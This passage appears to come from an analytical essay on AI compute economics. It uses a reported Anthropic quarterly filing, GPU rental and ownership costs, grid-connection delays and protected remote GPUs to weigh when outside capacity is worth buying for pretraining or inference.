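According to the same filing, short-term contracts caused most of the company's return to an operating loss. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its multi-year agreements. The operating loss was $567 million, so paying about 11% less for that capacity would have eliminated it. A $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss. The filing is evidence that long commitments are cheaper, but it is weak evidence about training, because Anthropic bought the extra capacity to meet customer demand.

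### Scarcity and speed

Anthropic knew that short-term computing was expensive and still expects to use more of it. This suggests that speed is a better argument for outside capacity than a low price, because a developer may have no other way to get GPUs soon enough. An owned H100 costs $1.57 an hour, but that low cost is of little use to a developer that needs the GPU next month. Epoch AI notes that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process.

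*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models the cost of such delays by adding the value of idle GPUs to the price of electricity. In one case, raising that value from $1 to $4 per GPU-hour raised the adjusted price from $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour. Varying the price of natural gas across its whole range changed the result by less than 5% in either direction. A developer in that position would pay more for power to start sooner, and might pay more for GPUs for the same reason.

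Scarcity also raises the real cost of using an owned cluster. If the developer could use its GPUs to serve paying customers or rent them out at market prices, training a model on them means giving up that income. The right baseline is then closer to the market rent than to the $1.57 cost of owning an H100, and the price ratio returns to about 0.7. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which suggests it could pay well above its usual rate for computing and still cover the cost. That ratio is an average, though, and the last GPU it rents may earn much less.

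But distributed pretraining wastes scarce GPUs, because at the efficiencies used above it takes about 1.5 protected remote GPUs to do the work of one in a cluster. The marketplaces that sell protected GPUs are also small, so a developer that needs thousands of GPUs quickly will usually have to go to a large cloud, as Anthropic did, and can rent them all in one location.

Outside capacity is more useful for well-configured inference, which protection slows by only 1–3%. A developer could move inference from 100 of its own GPUs to about 103 protected remote GPUs of the same type, freeing its own for pretraining. The hosts could still try to copy the weights, so the developer would want to send out its older or less valuable models first.
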